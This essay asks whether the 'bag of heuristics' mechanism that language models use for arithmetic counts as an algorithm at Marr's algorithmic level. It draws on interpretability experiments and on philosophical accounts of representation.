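# Does an unordered collection of heuristics satisfy Marr's algorithmic level?

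## Marr's three levels and what the middle one asks for

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s, argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries them out. Researchers now apply his scheme to artificial neural networks, but one finding about those networks is hard to fit into it. When a language model answers the prompt "85 + 73 =" with 158, one small rule responds because the sum lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Another responds because both numbers are odd, and it favours even answers. Many more rules respond to other patterns, the model adds up all their contributions, and 158 gets the highest score. No single rule performs the addition. Nikankin, Reusch and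 colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reported a mechanism of roughly this kind in four language models and called it a "bag of heuristics". They deny that it is a "robust" algorithm. The subject here is the separate question of whether it is an algorithm in Marr's sense or only a description of the machinery.

The answer matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, because researchers in that field define their work in terms of algorithms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field's modern form partly to the "Circuits" programme of 2020, whose founders pictured a network as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. If a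 bag of heuristics is not an algorithm, then a researcher who has identified every rule in the bag has not yet translated any of the network's computations under the 2025 definition.

### The cash register

In "The Philosophy and the Approach", the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) explains why he came to want separate levels. In 1969 he had proposed a theory of the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills. It disappointed him because, even if it was correct, nobody could use it to program a mechanical arm. He had the same complaint about recordings from single brain cells. Physiologists had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but nobody could use this finding to program a hand-detector. He used a supermarket cash register to illustrate the kind of understanding he wanted.

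At the computational level, what the register does is addition. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number; the order and grouping of the numbers make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. All of this holds in any notation. Marr also wanted to know why the register adds and does not, say, multiply, and he found the reason in shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr says that these rules define addition. (Strictly they are the axioms of a commutative group, which some other operations also satisfy, but they do rule out multiplying the prices: one free item would wipe out the bill.)

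Marr's algorithmic level specifies how the register adds. At this level, one chooses "a representation for the input and for the output of the process" and "an algorithm by which the transformation may actually be accomplished". For the register, he suggests Arabic numerals and the rule that children learn at school: add the least significant digits first, and carry if the sum exceeds 9. Here the input and output share a representation because both are numbers. The two can also differ, as in a Fourier transform, which takes a signal that varies over time and returns a description of it by frequency. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, place the fact that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers at the computational level, and the choice among Arabic, Roman and binary numerals at the algorithmic level.

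The implementation level concerns the physical device. Marr mentions mechanical and electronic registers, and wires and transistors. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) explains that a digit might be either a position on a metal wheel with ten notches or a pattern of electrical states in a logic circuit.

### Three requirements

Marr's wording yields two conditions for a description at the middle level, and the place of that level above the hardware yields one more.

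The description has to specify what represents the input and the output, and in what form, because a form that makes one fact about a number explicit can obscure another. It also has to give a procedure for getting from the input to the output. The carrying rule meets this condition, because a clerk who had never heard of addition could follow it, but "the register adds" does not. Nikankin and colleagues describe a bag of heuristics as an "unordered combination" of rules, and a reader who thinks of algorithms as recipes will doubt that this is a procedure, because the rules don't come as a sequence of steps.

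The remaining condition is that the description must leave out the hardware and still explain the behaviour. Marr compares this abstraction to the way physicists relate the temperature of a gas in a bottle to its pressure without writing an equation for every particle. Bechtel and Shagrir say that without such a description, investigators would have to measure every part of each mechanism, put the interactions into equations and simulate the whole, and the simulation would be their only explanation. A list of several thousand neurons and their effects may look worryingly close to such a simulation.

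Abstraction sacrifices some accuracy, but an idealized description must still match what the system does over some normal range of conditions. McClamrock points out that an adding machine that goes wrong only on astronomically large numbers is still, for practical purposes, an adder, whereas one that goes wrong on anything above 7 probably is not. He doubts that anyone can state in general how close the match must be, which leaves room for dispute about whether a network that gets most sums right counts as an adder.

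Marr does not require an algorithm to be efficient, elegant or free from error. He mentions efficiency and robustness as reasons for choosing one algorithm over another, so an algorithm can lack either. He also does not treat heuristics and algorithms as opposites. He complains that people in early artificial intelligence mistook a heuristic program for a theory of the task it performed, and so confused how the program worked with what it did. Such a program lacks a computational theory, but it still has an algorithm, because it could not run without one.

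### Why the levels are only loosely coupled

Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely". The task and the hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but neither determines it. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for matching the images from the left and right eyes, one in 1976 and one in 1979, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception gave evidence against the earlier algorithm as an account of the brain and for the later one. Marr thought such experiments can be informative because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

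The algorithmic and implementation levels are just as loosely coupled. A child adding on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm that the transistors in the cash register implement. Marr also cites a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately produced the same situation in neural networks. They devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the expected sequence. The other two look for duplicates, since a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must contain them all. Sun and Toneva hard-coded each algorithm into a transformer, the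 type of network behind current language models, and then generated 100 variants of each that ran the same algorithm with different architectures and connection strengths. All 600 networks reached at least 96 per cent accuracy, so accuracy would hardly tell them apart, but comparing their internal activity did. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks running different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01.

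The experiment gives good reason to think that the algorithm a network runs is a fact about the network beyond the function it computes. It is less help with a network that nobody designed, because Sun and Toneva knew the six algorithms from having put them there, and ordinary training leaves no record of which algorithm a network has learned. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that one circuit (the subset of a network's parts that performs a given task) can fit several algorithms, and vice versa.

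Because the levels are only loosely coupled, it is also possible to explain something at the wrong level. Marr attributes the afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb mainly to the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube, however, is a line drawing that flips between two apparent depths. A brain network with two stable states is presumably involved, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two possible three-dimensional readings.

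### How readers of Marr understand the middle level

Bechtel and Shagrir take the middle level to be about organization. They look for design principles, meaning patterns of connection that produce the same behaviour whatever parts fill the places in the pattern. In one of their examples, from cell biology, two components inhibit each other. Computer models by John Tyson and his collaborators showed that, over a wide range of settings, this arrangement works as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has fallen well below that strength. We can understand why without knowing which molecules are involved. This reading demands abstraction, since a pattern that holds for only one set of parts explains little, but it doesn't require an ordered procedure. Two components that inhibit each other have no first or last step, and Bechtel and Shagrir still count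 such analyses as the type Marr had in mind. An unordered collection of heuristics may therefore qualify more easily on their reading than on one that requires a sequence of steps.

*The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) describes the middle level as the processes and representations that give rise to behaviour. In a digital computer, this level is the program, with the hardware below it and the program's specification above. Love acknowledges the standard criticism that countless algorithms produce the same output. This has caused trouble in his own field, where psychologists have argued for decades over whether people categorise things by comparing them with remembered examples or with an abstract prototype. On one classic task, both models fit people's choices very well. In 2013, Love and two colleagues tried to decide between them by testing which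 model's internal states better matched brain activity, and the model based on remembered examples did. He concludes that methods like this remove the separation between algorithm and implementation, and he wonders whether Marr's distinctions are still necessary. If he is right, asking whether something is an algorithm or merely an implementation is a less precise question than it sounds.

McClamrock goes further and reads Marr's three levels as three kinds of question that one can ask about any layer of a system: what its structure is, what its parts contribute to the working of the whole, and how its basic operations are carried out. Another program, rather than hardware, may carry out those operations. The levels cannot be a count of layers, because a computer has many, including logic gates, machine code, a program in a language such as Lisp, and the accounting job the program performs.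 How many algorithmic layers a system has is then an empirical matter, and the number could be none, one or several. McClamrock applies this to a 1985 dispute in which the psychologist Donald Broadbent claimed the algorithmic level for traditional models of the mind and demoted neural-network models to implementation, while James McClelland and David Rumelhart claimed the same level for their networks. McClamrock saw no point in the dispute. On his reading, a set of rules could be an algorithm for addition and also the implementation of a single step, "add these", in a longer calculation.

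On a fairly safe reading of Marr, the levels are ways of analysing a system rather than layers within it, since he presents them as the levels at which one must *understand* a machine. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats them the same way and adds that using a particular formalism does not commit one to a particular level. Writing a bag of heuristics as a weighted sum or a list of neurons therefore does not make it an algorithm or hardware, respectively.

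Allen Newell and John Anderson both wanted to divide the middle level, separating algorithms from the cognitive architecture that executes them, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. This division would matter for a bag of heuristics, because one could then assign the rules to the algorithm and the adding-up to the architecture.

### The parts of a network

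A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron has an activation, a number that indicates how strongly the input matches the pattern that neuron responds to. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, a whole number such as 158 is a single token. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, then turns the scores into probabilities. A rule "favours" an answer when its neuron raises that answer's logit.

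Researchers test whether a neuron contributes to the output by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measuring how much worse the output gets. If ablating the neurons behind one rule reduces accuracy more on sums the rule applies to than on other sums, the rule probably helps produce the answers.

Ku and colleagues list artificial neurons and circuits under the implementation level, and studies of a model's errors and similarity judgements under the algorithmic level. By that classification, anything discovered neuron by neuron would count as implementation by definition. But they also say that neural networks blur the line between the two levels, and Marr was less strict than their table. He thought that recordings from neurons bear mostly on the hardware but can, if interpreted with extreme caution, help reveal which representations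 a system uses. Love imagines a scanner that records the state of every neuron in a brain at every moment, and he doubts that its output would by itself suggest how to teach a class or treat depression. Researchers who can run an artificial network on their own machines already have the equivalent of that scanner. They can read every activation, but they still disagree about whether they are looking at an algorithm.

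## What a bag of heuristics is, and how one does arithmetic

A bag of heuristics has a short formal definition. Let $x$ be the input, such as a pair of numbers to add, and let $y$ stand for any answer the system could give. Heuristic $i$ has a condition, $c_i(x)$, which equals 1 when the input fits the heuristic's pattern and 0 when it doesn't. It also has a vote, $v_i(y)$, for every possible answer, and this number is higher for the answers that the heuristic favours. To score an answer, the system adds up the votes of all the heuristics whose conditions hold:

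$$S(y) = \sum_i c_i(x)\,v_i(y)$$

It then outputs the answer with the highest score. Adding the votes and taking the highest total is the combination rule.

A bag is unordered in two respects. Its heuristics' outputs can be added in any order without changing the sum, and no heuristic uses another's output, because every condition depends only on the input. A bag therefore differs from ordered heuristics such as take-the-best, which checks one cue at a time and stops as soon as a cue favours one option.

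### A bag that adds two digits

Nine heuristics are enough to add any two digits from 0 to 9. The result can be any whole number from 0 to 18, and each heuristic that fires gives one vote to every number in that range that fits its pattern. Two deal with parity. One fires when the result is odd and votes for all the odd numbers, and the other does the same for even numbers. Five deal with the remainder after dividing the result by 5, one for each remainder from 0 to 4. The last two deal with size, one for results from 0 to 9 and one for results from 10 to 18.

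For 7 + 8, three of the nine heuristics fire: those for odd results, for results that leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 5, and for results from 10 to 18. Six candidate answers get more than one vote, but only 15 gets three.

| Candidate | Odd | Remainder 0 | 10 to 18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **15** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
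| 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The method works for all 100 pairs of digits. Parity and the remainder after division by 5 together determine the last digit of the sum (an odd multiple of 5, for example, must end in 5), and the size heuristic determines whether a 1 comes before it. No single heuristic comes close to determining the sum. The one for odd results, for example, supports nine different numbers equally.

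Deleting the heuristic for odd results leaves the candidates 10 and 15 tied on 7 + 8, with two votes each. All other sums with odd totals also end in ties, but sums with even totals still come out right. In a network that uses a bag of heuristics, ablating one heuristic should likewise impair some sums and leave others intact.

The conditions in this toy bag concern the result, which the system doesn't have yet, so it must check them using the two digits. Parity is easy to check, because the sum is odd exactly when one digit is odd and the other is even. Checking whether 7 + 8 is at least 10 without adding is harder, although the system could use a list of the 45 pairs that total at least 10. The definition allows any method of checking, so checking the conditions may involve some of the arithmetic.

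### Locating the neurons in a language model

Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic, and they give the most detail on Llama3-8B. The prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fitted into one token. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of the additions right, 96 per cent of the subtractions, 92 per cent of the divisions and 84 per cent of the multiplications. To find the mechanism behind correct answers, the researchers analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly.

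A transformer has two main types of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's position in the text to another's. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, are blocks of neurons that process the information at each position separately. To find out which components matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activation with the one recorded from the first prompt. If this made 38 more probable or 158 less probable, the component was contributing to the answer.

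The important components formed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, that of the equals sign, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Nikankin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer off the activations at each layer and position. These were highly accurate only at the final position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

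They then tested whether the circuit could do the job without the rest of the model. They replaced every component outside it with its average activation over all the arithmetic prompts, and divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. Writing this ratio as $NL$, they defined the circuit's faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

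where "nothing" is the model with all its components set to their averages. The circuit scored 0.96 on average, and its lowest score was 0.90, for multiplication. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of the sums right, since a wrong answer can win while the correct one is close behind.

Like the score in the definition, an MLP's output is a sum. It has one term for each neuron, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed list of weights called its value vector. The activation plays the part of $c_i(x)$, except that it can take many values and not just 0 and 1. The value vector, which researchers can translate into logits for particular tokens, plays the part of $v_i(y)$. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write out the same sum in a follow-up study of three Llama models. But every MLP of this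 kind produces such a sum, whatever the network is computing, so evidence for a bag of heuristics has to come from the individual neurons.

When Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons (about 1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers. The sets of important neurons for two operations overlapped by 54 per cent on average, so they analysed each operation as a separate circuit.

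### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues identified five types of heuristic by plotting each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and checking which tokens its value vector promoted.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in a certain interval | subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | a number leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with a result that 8 divides exactly |
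| Pattern | the digits of a number fit a template | additions whose result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | both numbers in the prompt are the same | subtractions with a result of 0 |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small, unrelated set | divisions with a result of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They then wrote a program to do the sorting. If a rule covers 1,000 prompts, the program finds the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron responds most strongly. For rules about the result, it also takes into account how much the neuron's value vector favours the correct answer. If the two lists overlap by at least 60 per cent, the program assigns the rule to the neuron. One neuron can match several rules. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons examined (the 200 most important in each of 16 layers) matched at least one rule.

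The 60 per cent threshold is more demanding for some rules than for others. Only about 9 per cent of the subtractions have a result from 150 to 180, so a neuron that responded at random would overlap with that rule by about 9 per cent. A rule for even results covers half of all additions, so the same neuron would overlap with it by about 50 per cent. A match is therefore good evidence for a narrow range but rather weak evidence for parity. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types by looking for patterns people can identify. They found no clear pattern in the neurons that matched none of the types, but think these could also belong to the bag.

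### Removing heuristics

A neuron can respond to a pattern without affecting the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, for each heuristic, they chose 100 prompts that it applied to and 100 that it didn't, then set the activations of all its neurons to zero. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the prompts that the heuristic applied to, which is the same pattern of damage as in the toy bag. On those prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent.

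A fall of 29 points looks mild next to the toy, where deleting the heuristic for odd results spoils every odd total. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some heuristics fail to fire on prompts they should apply to, so removing them makes no difference there. Several unrelated heuristics also support each correct answer, so the others can often make up for the loss of one.

The other experiment removed many of a prompt's heuristics at once. For each prompt, they used the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then ablated the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. They found similar effects in the other three models. This experiment is more convincing because they could predict from the arithmetic alone which neurons the model needed for a particular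 sum.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the model had used a different mechanism earlier in training. They repeated their analysis on published copies of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps up to the final 143,000. At every stage, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. On average, the heuristic neurons that remained at the end of training accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at each stage. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. However, Pythia-6.9B is a poor model in which to look for one, because even after full training it gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. It gets 75 per cent of divisions right, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

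### Why the bag gets some sums wrong

To explain Llama3-8B's errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They tested two explanations. The first was that too few heuristics apply to some sums, but on average more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts that the model got wrong. The second was that the heuristics support the correct answer too weakly, either because some fail to fire or because their value vectors give too little weight to the right token. Consistent with this, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower when the model was wrong.

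This is only a partial explanation, because a bag selects the answer with the highest total, so votes for rival answers matter as much as votes for the correct one. In the toy bag, three votes are enough for 15 because no other candidate gets more than two. Nikankin and colleagues measured the support for the correct answer but not for the wrong answer that beat it. Comparing the two might show a clearer difference.

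### Direct and indirect heuristics

All nine heuristics in the toy bag promote particular results. Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics like these direct, meaning that the neuron's activation depends on both numbers in the prompt and its value vector promotes the tokens for suitable results. One example is the neuron for subtractions with a result from 150 to 180.

An indirect heuristic responds to the numbers in the prompt separately, and its value vector often carries information for later layers instead of favouring suitable answers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires on additions that contain a small number, but the tokens it favours most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection with the sums.

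In the first layer, Nikankin and colleagues found even simpler neurons: one that fires for numbers near 17 or 170, one for numbers above 100, and one for numbers that end in 8. They suggest that the later heuristics use this information after the attention heads copy it to the final position.

The real mechanism is partly ordered, because a neuron in a late layer can depend on the output of neurons in earlier ones, whereas in the formal definition every condition depends on the input alone. Swapping two neurons within a layer would change nothing, but moving a neuron from layer 30 to layer 16 could cut it off from information it needs. The order in which the votes are added at the end still doesn't matter, as the definition requires.

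Figures from Naganna and colleagues give a rough idea of what share of the heuristics are direct. They looked for neurons that contribute to arithmetic whether the prompt is a bare sum, a word problem or Python code, and sorted them using Nikankin and colleagues' method. For bare additions in Llama-3-8B, they assigned 1,813 labels for patterns in the result and 491 for patterns in the numbers being added. So nearly four-fifths of the labels describe direct heuristics, although a neuron can have more than one label. The simple definition fits most of the labelled neurons if one takes their conditions as given. Nikankin and colleagues show that information about the separate numbers is available to the late neurons, but they don't show step by step how a late neuron comes to fire only when the result is between 150 and 180.

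Naganna and colleagues also took prompts that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. This is good evidence that the same neurons carry the answer in all three formats. It is weaker evidence that they compute it by heuristics, since copying activations that already carry the right answer might correct the output even if the model computed it another way. Also, only 54 per cent of the shared neurons for addition received the same labels in all three formats.

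### "Neither robust algorithms nor memorization"

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They argue against memorization because the heuristics are general. For example, the rule for results from 150 to 180 covers more than 4,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300, so the neuron has not simply stored the answer to one of them. But they describe each neuron as a memorized heuristic, and they place the whole mechanism somewhere between memorization and an algorithm.

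"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" uses the vertical addition that children learn at school as its example of a robust algorithm. Marr chose the same procedure for his cash register. A bag of heuristics differs from it in two ways that matter to the paper's argument. Llama3-8B makes mistakes even with numbers up to 300, while the school method works for numbers of any size. The heuristics are also unrelated to one another, unlike the steps of the school method, which form one coherent procedure.

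Nikankin and colleagues do not define "algorithm" by Marr's levels, and their wording varies in strength. In the paper, they suggest that the models may not be using "a single, cohesive algorithm". On their project page, they refer to the "current lack of an arithmetic algorithm within LLMs", which is a stronger claim. Their experiments support the weaker one better. Marr does not require an algorithm to be free from error, so one can accept all their findings and leave open whether a bag of heuristics satisfies his algorithmic level.

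The school method also needs separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues think models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently from the four they studied. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read each number as a single token.

### Heuristics outside arithmetic

Researchers have reported a similar mechanism in OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned from random games to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about the positions of pieces accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, while the rest probably take part in less rule-like computations. When they ablated the neurons for one pattern of pieces, a move's probability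 fell nearly twice as much when that pattern made the move legal as when a different pattern did.

In the LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, Sodium (2024) proposes that heuristics might explain neural networks in general. Sodium calls this *The Heuristics Hypothesis* and defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. For example, one heuristic strengthens the network's representation of a dog when it detects a dog's ears and snout, and another returns Paris when the input concerns the location of the Eiffel Tower. Sodium suggests that networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in new ways, and that even planning could consist of heuristics. A single run of a large network might involve between a thousand and a million of them.

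Sodium concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the bag can be any size. A more testable version holds that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics and how they work together. Sodium also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will tend to find more evidence for the heuristics.

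Sodium's bag differs from the sum of votes in the formal definition given here because it lets heuristics use the outputs of those in earlier layers. It therefore includes the school method of addition. One rule could find the last digit of the result, another could decide whether to carry, and a third could use the carry to find the next digit. A network that ran Marr's cash-register procedure this way would be a bag of heuristics in Sodium's sense, but not under the formal definition.

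## Whether a bag has representations and a procedure

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr defines a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", together with an account of how the system does this. By "formal" he means only that the system has a set of symbols and rules for combining them. His examples are numeral systems. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, which makes explicit that it consists of three tens and seven ones, 100101 in binary, which makes the powers of 2 explicit, and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Every system makes some facts easy to find and others hard. In Arabic numerals, anyone can tell at a glance whether a number is a power of 10 but not whether it is a power of 2, and in binary the reverse is true. Marr considers the difficulty of multiplying with Roman numerals a key reason why Roman culture did not develop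 mathematics as Arabic cultures did.

Marr's requirement, read literally, concerns only the input and the output. Any language model meets it, because it takes in tokens and gives every token a score. But tokens are arbitrary labels, and the label for 158 doesn't by itself show that 158 is even or close to 160, so a model that adds needs a further description of the numbers. If a bag of heuristics is an algorithm, the heuristics have to provide that description.

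The nine heuristics for adding two digits provide a representation in Marr's sense. They represent 15 as odd, as leaving a remainder of 0 when divided by 5, and as lying between 10 and 18. The nine patterns are the symbols, and the rule for combining them is to choose one parity, one remainder and one size. Of the 20 possible combinations, 19 each fit exactly one number from 0 to 18. The other would describe 19, which is not the sum of two digits. Like Marr's numerals, the system makes only some information explicit. It shows directly whether a number is odd or even, but not whether it is divisible by 3.

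Detectors that work in isolation can still form a system. In the toy bag, the patterns jointly identify a number that none of them identifies alone. This is harder to show for Llama3-8B, because its ranges overlap, some of its heuristics fail to fire, and no known rule determines which heuristics must occur together. Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's activations as a whole, not from a list of the heuristics that had fired, so the classifiers' success doesn't show that such a list would be enough to identify the answer.

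The objection also has a philosophical version. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, describes a family of theories on which representations are internal entities that correlate with or correspond to things in the world and interact in algorithms to perform some task. On these theories, detectors that never interacted would not count as representations. The heuristics in a bag do interact, but only when the network adds up their votes. This interaction is more limited than carrying a digit from one column to the next, but it still makes the effect of each vote depend on the others.

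### What a single neuron represents

Machine learning practitioners often call any internal activation a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding argues that explanations of language models usually need the stricter notion used by philosophers of cognitive science. Harding notes that if models had no representations in this stricter sense, one could explain them only at Marr's computational or implementation level, not at the algorithmic level.

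Harding proposes three criteria, each with a test:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about a property of the input. To test this, researchers train a classifier to predict the property from the activations and check that it succeeds on inputs it has not seen.
- *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task. If researchers remove the information and leave everything else unchanged, the output should get worse in the way one would expect.
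- *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. If researchers correct the information on an input that the system got wrong, the output should improve.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

One candidate is the neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions with a result from 150 to 180. It carries some information about the result, but not much. One bit is the information provided by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative result are equally likely, identifying the result takes about 8 bits. Even a perfect detector for the range from 150 to 180 would supply slightly less than half a bit on average.

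The evidence that the model uses this information comes from ablation. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy usually fell further on the prompts that the heuristic applied to. Harding's test is stricter, because it requires the experimenter to leave all other information intact. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it carries, and some neurons match several heuristics. The kind of error also matters. Harding gives the example of a model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the model should hesitate between "is" and "are". If it switches from "is" to "was", its performance may have got worse, but this doesn't show that it was using the number of the subject. Similarly, a model that has lost only the information about range should still tend to give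 even answers to 226 − 68, but answers of the wrong size. We can't tell from a fall in accuracy whether the errors are of this kind, so the ablation results support the claim that the model uses the information but don't quite establish it.

The range neuron could also misrepresent a result. If it fired on a subtraction whose result was 190, it would raise the scores of 31 wrong answers, and switching it off should help the model. Harding requires only that such errors be possible in principle, so this criterion is easy to meet. Naganna and colleagues came close to her correction test when they repaired failed sums by copying in activations from successful ones. However, they replaced many neurons at once, so their experiments cannot show what any one neuron represents. On balance, the case that the range neuron represents the range is good, and its weakest part is the evidence about use.

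### The neuron that misses 226

Nikankin and colleagues illustrate a less reliable heuristic with a neuron that fires for most prompts whose first number is even, but not for "226 − 68 =". They don't claim to have measured such a neuron. It would carry nearly a full bit of information about whether the first number is even, and one could test whether the model used that information with the same method as for the range neuron. It is harder to decide whether the neuron misrepresents 226. It may represent "even" and get 226 wrong, or it may represent "even, but not 226" and make no mistake.

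Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the problem of how a representation can have a definite content when it is also causally connected to cases of error. One influential answer is that the content depends on the function that evolution, or a history of successful use, has given the representation. Language models are shaped by training instead of evolution, and training presumably strengthened this neuron because it helped with even numbers in general. It is hard to see why training would have favoured an exception for 226, which is a reason to say that the neuron represents "even" and sometimes fails.

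Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a similar case on a larger scale. They imagine a network that matches a simple algorithm on every input except one. Strictly speaking, they say, the network implements a messier algorithm that includes the exception, and does so without error. To say that the network misrepresents the odd input, we have to prefer the simple algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that this preference might be justified if a larger system tends to correct the network's response to that input, or if simpler algorithms better predict what the network will do. If they are right, whether a heuristic has misfired depends partly on which description of the whole bag we have good reason to adopt.

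It is also unclear whether not firing can count as an error. In the formal definition, a heuristic that doesn't fire adds no support to any answer, so when the neuron doesn't fire on 226, the correct answer loses some support but no particular wrong answer gains any. That looks more like a missing representation than a false one, and Harding distinguishes between the two. But she also holds that a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding the whole pattern of activations. If later layers treat a zero from this neuron as a sign that the number is odd, the zero on 226 misrepresents it. Researchers could investigate this by making the neuron fire on prompts with 226 that the model gets wrong. If the model's answers improved, that would suggest it relies on the neuron to detect even numbers, including 226.

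Some accounts of representation avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats this requirement as redundant in its account of what it takes for a model to have beliefs. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Robust behaviour persists through small changes in circumstances, but it need not succeed. A neuron that responds to almost all even numbers could therefore meet these conditions despite missing 226. Yetman places explanations that use such states at roughly Marr's algorithmic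 level.

### Who chose the categories?

Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns that people can recognise, so one can object that "between 150 and 180" is part of the researchers' description and not part of the network.

The researchers chose which patterns to look for but not whether the neurons would fit them, and some neurons fitted none. They used their categories to predict which neurons a particular sum would depend on. If the categories had been unrelated to how the network works, ablating those neurons should have done no more damage than ablating the same number of other neurons.

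The objection is stronger against the exact boundaries. A neuron that matches "150 to 180" with an overlap of 60 per cent might match "145 to 185" nearly as well, and its activation may fade gradually towards the edges of the range. Harding allows for such cases. When two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. She also expects some of the properties that matter inside a model to be "alien", meaning that they don't match any existing human concept. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues could not classify may be examples.

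Approximate boundaries are not a serious problem for Marr's definition. It requires a specification of how the system describes things, and a researcher can specify a gradual response as precisely as a sharp one by giving the activation for each result. A different set of categories would undermine the claim if it predicted the effects of interventions much better.

### Whether an algorithm needs an order of steps

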